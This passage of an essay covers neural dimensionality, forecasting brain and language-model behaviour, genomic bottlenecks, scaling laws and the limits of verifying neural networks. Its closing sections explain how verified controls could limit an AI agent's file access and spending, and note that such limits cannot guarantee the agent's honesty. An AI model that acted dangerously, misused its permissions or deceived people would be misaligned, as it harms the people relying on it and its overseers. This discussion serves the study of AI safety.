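Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The participation ratio gives so much weight to the strongest components that a long tail of weak ones hardly affects it. A pure 1/*n* spectrum shows how large the difference can be:

| Measure | Spectrum with 10,000 dimensions | Spectrum with 1 million dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the first 10 | 30% | 20% |
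| Dimensions needed for half | 75 | 750 |
| Dimensions needed for 90% | 3,760 | 237,000 |
| Participation ratio | 58 | 126 |

When the number of dimensions increases a hundredfold, the number needed to capture 90 per cent of the variance rises more than sixtyfold, while the participation ratio roughly doubles. In a noisy recording, the participation ratio's slow growth might be hard to distinguish from levelling off.

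The choice of measure probably explains only part of the difference, because Dahmen and colleagues report that counts based on explained variance also grow more slowly than the number of neurons. They studied local networks and measured dimensionality separately within periods of steady activity, whereas Vaziri's laboratory recorded the whole cortex as behaviour changed. Dimensionality could be limited in a local network even if it has no limit across the whole cortex. And even if the count is still rising at a million neurons, it could level off in a larger recording.

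### How well can anyone forecast brain activity?

A low-dimensional description of brain activity would be most useful if it made the activity easy to forecast, and the clearest success is in the worm *C. elegans*. *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands* describes the worm's brain activity as movement around a set of loops. Two variables, which loop the activity is on and how far around it has gone, are enough to predict, up to 30 seconds ahead, the timing of commands such as reversing. The model used about 100 neurons, but 15 were enough to simulate the activity faithfully. It also worked for worms in which the researchers had identified as few as eight of the same neurons.

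In theory, a long enough recording of a single neuron can reveal the state of a whole system if the system's parts strongly influence one another. Only some of the worm's neurons were good enough to do this, and the researchers expect that larger brains may first have to be divided into weakly connected parts. The worms also lived in a simple environment, so the ceiling Gao and Ganguli described applies to them too.

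At the scale of whole human brains, simple models also do surprisingly well because measurements can hide nonlinear behaviour. Erfan Nozari and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear models of resting brain activity, using magnetic resonance scans of 700 people and electrodes implanted in 122 others. Linear models, in which each region's next value is a weighted sum of recent values, predicted the next measurement best. Individual neurons are far from linear, but the scans average over huge numbers of them. If a thousand neurons switch on at evenly spaced thresholds, the number of active neurons rises in an almost straight line as the input increases. Nozari and colleagues showed that measurement noise, limited data and averaging over time can also hide nonlinear behaviour.

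A linear model is reducible because we can compute its state many steps ahead by repeatedly squaring its matrix of weights. But it can still have many variables and forecast only a short time ahead. A model of 100 regions that looks back one step has 10,000 weights, and unpredictable inputs to each region soon make its forecasts unreliable. Linear models also succeed partly because of how scanners measure the brain. Their success shows that the measurements contain little detectable nonlinear structure, but the brain itself could still be nonlinear.

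Forecasting single cells is harder. ZAPBench, a benchmark published in 2025, uses a two-hour recording of about 70,000 neurons across most of one larval zebrafish's brain. Given a short stretch of activity, models must predict the activity of every neuron for roughly the next half-minute. The benchmark compares them with simple baselines, such as each neuron's recent average or its usual response to the same stimulus. These baselines are important because activity in such recordings changes slowly, so a forecast of no change can look impressive. Trained models can do better than the baselines, but their errors grow as they predict further ahead. The fish forecasts extend about as far as the worm forecasts, but predicting when a worm will reverse is much easier than predicting 70,000 separate neurons.

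Another way to predict activity is to start from the brain's wiring diagram, called a connectome. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues did this in 2024 for 64 types of neuron in the fruit fly's visual system. The connectome showed how the neurons were connected, but not how strongly or quickly each type responds. The researchers gave all neurons of the same type the same settings, and trained these settings until the simulated network could detect motion. The network's activity then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies that had not been used in training. A few hundred trained settings are enough for tens of thousands of neurons because the eye's wiring repeats across the visual field. But predicting activity still requires running the whole network.

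Models trained on recordings of brain activity can predict neural responses without a map of the wiring. In 2025, a group led by Andreas Tolias published an artificial neural network trained on activity from the visual cortex of mice watching natural videos. With a little extra data from a new mouse, it could predict that mouse's responses, including responses to artificial patterns unlike the videos. It predicts neural activity quickly, but it has millions of weights, so it is neither a short description nor one with few variables.

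The variance spectrum can help researchers choose between learned models. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that image-recognition networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to pictures had spectra closer to the macaque's and predicted its neurons' responses better. This fits the argument that the visual cortex needs a smooth code. The full spectrum provided information here that a count of the leading dimensions would have missed.

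### Does low dimensionality explain anything?

Gao and Ganguli borrow the physicist Richard Feynman's test for understanding a theory, which is whether we can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. They would hesitate to say they understood a brain if they could predict its behaviour only by simulating it in detail. By this test, the two variables in the worm model are an advance, because we can use them to predict, without simulating the worm's neurons, when it is likely to reverse.

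Finding a few strong components achieves much less. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated MOS 6502, the microprocessor in several early home computers and games consoles. They could record all 3,510 of its transistors while it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers already understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check what the methods found.

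The methods found plenty of structure in the chip but explained very little about how it works. When Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time, some of the losses stopped one game but not the others. These transistors do basic jobs that aren't specific to any game, though a neuroscientist might call the ones that stopped Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors". When the researchers reduced the transistors' activity to a few components, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signals that control reading from and writing to memory. These features are real, but nobody could work out from them how the chip adds two numbers or follows a program.

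Engineers designed the microprocessor to do exact logic, so one failed part can stop everything, while brains often tolerate the loss of some neurons. Methods that fail on the chip might work better on a brain. But the study shows that a low-dimensional summary can be accurate and still omit the computation. A chip's clock drives a lot of activity but contains no information about the program, while a single bit that decides which instruction comes next barely affects the total variance. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Claude, where patterns that accounted for less than a tenth of the variation had large effects on the answers.

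The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that the simplicity neuroscientists find may come partly from how they study the brain. They pick a narrow task, restrict the animal's movements, average over many trials and set aside whatever the model doesn't fit. The patterns that remain can be real and useful, but they may describe the brain only under those conditions.

Gao and Ganguli's ceiling makes part of this argument testable. The simplicity may come entirely from the task if the number of dimensions is close to the maximum the task allows, but something in the brain must be restricting the activity if the number is far below it. Their results for reaching support Chirimuuta. The preserved patterns that Gallego and colleagues found across several tasks count somewhat against her, although wrist movements and grasping are a small part of what a monkey can do. Vaziri's recordings involved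 no task to learn and no averaging over trials, yet sixteen dimensions still held half of the variance. Task design alone is therefore unlikely to explain those few strong dimensions, although the experimental setting still limited the mouse's behavior, since a mouse can do far fewer things under a microscope than in a field.

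## What can be foretold about a network or a brain without running it?

A network with no short description may still have a simple origin. Lillicrap and Kording point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, though nobody can summarise its millions of weights after training. They propose explaining the network instead by its architecture, its objective (the score that training tries to improve), its learning rule (how each error changes the weights) and its training data. They think neuroscientists should likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

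### Is a recipe an explanation?

Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a short list of rules for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording suspect that any short list would leave out rules that still matter a great deal. Recognising objects seems to be similar. By 2019, engineers had trouble shrinking networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and the smaller networks were no easier to understand.

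Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the world, which is full of facts that no one could work out from general principles. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. People know about roughly 30,000 kinds of object and have similar knowledge about each. For the same reason, Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a brain can be summarized by quantities like the pressure and temperature of a gas. Gas molecules are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life.

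The recipe is short only if we leave out the training data. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has about 60 million weights, which take up about 240 megabytes, while its training photographs take up more than 100 gigabytes. Lillicrap and Kording accept this and hope only to separate compact principles from data that nobody can compress.

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of Go, the training code and the random number generator's seed determine every weight in such a network, provided the hardware repeats the calculation exactly. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore small, however many weights it has. Like row 1,000,000 of Rule 30, it has a short description, but the only known way to get it from that description is to run the computation.

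Knowing how a Go network learned isn't enough to predict its next move. Gao and Ganguli noted that researchers can know an artificial network's connections, learning rule and entire training history, and still have to ask what it would mean to understand the network.

A recipe is more useful for predicting what happens when one of the ingredients changes. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, for example, the networks that learned modular addition only memorised their training pairs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that networks' internal complexity typically falls when they switch from memorising to generalising. So the learning rule can indicate what kind of solution to expect, but not its details. Lillicrap and Kording consider a description good if a programmer could use it to build the network without training. The wave formula for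 modular addition nearly passes this test, but no description of a network that recognises cats comes close.

### How much can a genome specify?

The same question arises for brains, with the genome as the recipe. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A human brain has some 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. A list with one bit per synapse would be about 17,000 times too long to fit in the genome. Identifying the neuron at the far end of each synapse takes about 36 bits, so a list that did this would be roughly 600,000 times too long. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, find a gap of five to six orders of magnitude for the cortex alone.

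The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify which of its neurons connect. The worm has 302 neurons, so there are 302², or about 91,000, possible connections. Its genome could hold about 2,000 times the information needed to store one bit for each.

Human genes must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a wiring list, as *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) also argues. An adult brain may still need a description longer than 750 megabytes, because a short rule such as "connect to a tenth of your neighbours at random" can produce connections that take a long record to list, and experience adds information that was never in the genome. The figure of 6 billion bits limits only what genes can fix in advance, and the true amount is probably well below that. Lillicrap and Kording point out that the genome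 is highly redundant and that most genes probably have nothing to do with brains, although nobody knows how much the non-coding parts contribute.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Many animals can do complicated things soon after birth, so short wiring rules must be able to produce useful circuits. Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether such rules can do this in artificial networks by using a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a large one. The small network takes the labels of two neurons, written in binary, and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

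They trained the large network on its task for a while, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They put these approximate weights back into the large network as its new starting point and repeated the cycle. The aim was to make the large network perform well before any further training:

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct with normal training |
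|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.4 million | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time on either task. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights for the digits, accuracy fell to this level, so the small network had captured more than the overall mix of strong and weak connections. Compression still lowered accuracy from 98 to 94 per cent, which tripled the number of errors.

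Results in other tasks varied widely. A network that plays the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its performance at about 3,500-fold compression. For a simulated cheetah learning to run, Shuvaev and colleagues report excellent performance at only 4.9-fold compression, with modest losses beyond that. The uncompressed cheetahs often learned to tumble or slide on their backs, which earned as much reward as running normally. The compressed ones all ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50 per cent stronger.

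The small network sometimes captured features that were useful for other tasks. Weights from the photograph task, compressed 92-fold, helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as the full weights did. But compressed weights from the digit task made a network slower to learn to recognise clothes.

These experiments show that some networks that perform well have short wiring rules, but not that every trained network does, because the repeated cycles steer training towards networks that compress well. The compression is also far below the 600,000-fold that a human brain would need. Larger networks might compress further, since doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label but roughly quadruples the number of possible connections, but nobody knows whether they would still perform well. The method is also not a realistic model of evolution, because what the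 large network learns goes straight back into its genome.

### What does selection do with irreducible rules?

Wolfram (2026), in *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful*, argues that natural selection alone doesn't explain why living things have such varied and intricate forms. He thinks irreducibility provides the "raw material" and selection keeps whatever happens to work, much as training does in neural networks. He calls his framework ruliobiology and presents it as an abstract account of evolving rules, not a model of any particular organism.

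If development is irreducible, a biologist can find out what a mutation does only by growing the organism. This would severely limit what anyone could predict from a genome, but it wouldn't hinder natural selection, which already tests mutations this way. We can't infer from Wolfram's abstract systems how irreducible real development is. Intricate wiring doesn't require irreducibility, since the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces an unlimited grid that anyone can predict.

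Wolfram also expects selection to leave traces that people can read. In *What's Special about Life?* (2025), he describes pockets of reducibility as small identifiable mechanisms that become more visible when a system achieves a simple overall purpose. The compressed cheetahs fit this loosely, but the uncompressed ones had an equally simple purpose, so the limit on description length seems to have made the difference. Most of Wolfram's own trained rule arrays also had a simple purpose, and he couldn't see how they worked.

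### Forecasting a training run

Training a large language model can take months, but engineers can predict one important result from much smaller runs. That result is the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 5 per cent would have a loss of about 3. A scaling law predicts the loss from the amount of computation used in training, *C*:

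*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *AC*⁻ᵅ

Here *A* and *α* are positive constants, and *L*∞ is a floor that no amount of computation removes, because text is partly unpredictable.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted a version without the floor and found an exponent of about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve flattening, but they recognised that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

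*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that nearly all studies that fit the loss without a floor find an exponent close to 0.05. It also gives an exponent of about 0.154 for the part of the loss above a floor, which means that halving this part takes about 90 times as much computation. Both kinds of fit can match the same data yet give very different forecasts far beyond it.

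The best-known forecast is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models that each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that training, and the prediction was very accurate.

The scaling law is a pocket of reducibility in a practical sense. Nobody has proved that training is irreducible, but nobody knows how to find the final weights without it, and the scaling law predicts one number about the result, the loss, with a tiny share of the computation. The loss is an average over a huge quantity of text, which may explain its regularity. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) suggests that the loss is a sum of many parts that shrink at different rates,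 and that a power law appears only with enough computation. This is a hypothesis, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws as local empirical models rather than universal theorems.

### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

The loss doesn't measure whether a model can do arithmetic or write a program. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On a separate reasoning task, earlier models had become less accurate as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

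Such surprises are common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with lower loss on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used a different number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which training data seemed better. Lourie and colleagues note that better methods might overcome these problems.

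Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They found that −ln(accuracy) falls as a power law in the amount of computation. If a model gets 50 per cent of answers right and ten times as much computation halves −ln(accuracy), its accuracy rises to 71 per cent, and another tenfold increase raises it to 84 per cent. They fitted this formula to 12 popular benchmarks and predicted accuracy for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest, on school mathematics problems, was 5.6.

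The two results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models in much the same way, fitted the formula without the runs that scored close to chance, and didn't forecast very far ahead. Lourie and colleagues asked whether a trend could be assumed to hold across many tasks and experiments, which is a much harder test to pass.

A network can also learn to make the forecasts. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained one on the records of 144 training runs. Its inputs are a model's scores from the first fifth of a run and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and it predicts the remaining scores. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula, even though Hu and colleagues gave the formula the true future loss. The formula's error was about four times as large on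 models very different from those it was fitted to as on similar ones. The learned forecaster is fast, but with 19.5 million parameters it is hardly a compact description.

Forecasts over several years also have to allow for improvements in training methods, which can't be predicted from small training runs. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only the top 2 per cent of models exceed for a given amount of initial training. Estimates from older models still worked for newer ones on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics the best scores kept rising for the same amount of computation.

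### Does irreducibility rule out guarantees?

An accurate forecast of an average score doesn't guarantee that a model will never do something dangerous. Wolfram argued in a 2023 essay, *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, that because of irreducibility, an AI could always surprise its designers. They could prevent this only by limiting the AI to computations simple enough to foresee, which would make it much less powerful.

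The best mathematical support for this view is a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a procedure could tell whether any program ever prints the word "launch". If a program prints nothing, adding an instruction at its end to print "launch" makes a new program that prints the word exactly when the original finishes. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for any other property of this kind.

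But Rice's theorem only rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. It can still be possible to prove something about a particular program, even one whose computation is irreducible, especially if it was designed to make the proof easy. For example, a medical pump could run Rule 30 for a billion steps, use the centre column to choose a dose, and replace any dose above 10 milligrams with 10. Nobody could predict the dose without doing the computation, but anyone can see that it will never exceed 10 milligrams.

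In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that the seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, always does what its specification requires. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code, and they designed it with the proof in mind. Later proofs showed that the kernel stops any program running on it, reducible or not, from changing data the program has no permission to change, as long as the hardware works and the permissions are set up correctly.

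Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through a neural network. The pass always finishes, and there are finitely many possible inputs, so a computer could in principle check them all, but there are far too many to check in practice. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions. An AI agent that can run indefinitely and store unlimited notes is closer to the programs Rice's theorem covers. A time limit makes questions about the agent decidable again, though answering them would perhaps take a hopeless amount of computation.

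### What can verification prove about neural networks?

Verification tools work with ranges of inputs instead of checking inputs one at a time. Suppose a neuron computes 2*x* − *y* and outputs zero if the result is negative. If *x* is between 1 and 2 and *y* is between 0 and 1, the neuron's output must be between 1 and 4. The tool passes this range to the next layer and continues to the end of the network. If every output in the final range is safe, the tool has proved that the network is safe for all the inputs in the starting range.

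The ranges tend to become too wide because this method ignores how neurons' outputs are related. If two neurons always output the same number between 0 and 1, their difference is zero, but the method only shows that it is between −1 and 1. A tool can get exact answers by considering every combination of active and inactive neurons, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a tool that rules out most of these combinations without examining them. They used it on 45 networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. It proved some safety properties for whole regions of possible inputs and found violations of others. Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying such properties is NP-complete in general, so there is probably no method that is fast for every network.

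Later tools can handle networks with millions of weights. A 2022 competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the properties to be checked were much narrower, such as whether tiny changes to one picture could change the label the network gave it.

In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter had an image classifier label many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and took the most common label as the answer. They proved that if one label wins by a large enough margin, no small change to the picture can alter the answer. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so it holds even if the network is computationally irreducible. Because the method relies on a sample of noisy copies, each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which they set at one in a thousand.

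With this method, a network of about 25 million weights gave 49 per cent of ImageNet test pictures a correct label that was guaranteed to stay the same under very small changes to the picture. If the change is spread evenly over the picture, each colour value can move by only about a third of one step on the usual 256-step scale.

None of these methods comes close to guaranteeing that a large language model is safe. One reason is the model's size. Even for tiny transformers, compact proofs that used shortcuts gave weak guarantees. A deeper problem is that a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. "Never order a dose above 10 milligrams" is easy to state, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "never help anyone to cause serious harm", and what counts as harm often depends on facts outside the model.

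Testing can give statistical assurance without a proof. A model that fails in one conversation in a thousand has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 randomly chosen conversations without failing. Passing such a test is good evidence that failures are rarer than one in a thousand, as long as future conversations resemble the tested ones, which they don't when people deliberately look for failures.

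Wolfram is probably right that nobody will foresee everything a powerful AI does, but this doesn't rule out useful guarantees. Engineers can let an AI agent do unpredictable computations while a much simpler, verified program controls which files the agent can change or how much money it can spend. Such limits can't guarantee that the agent will use its permissions well or be honest in what it writes to people.
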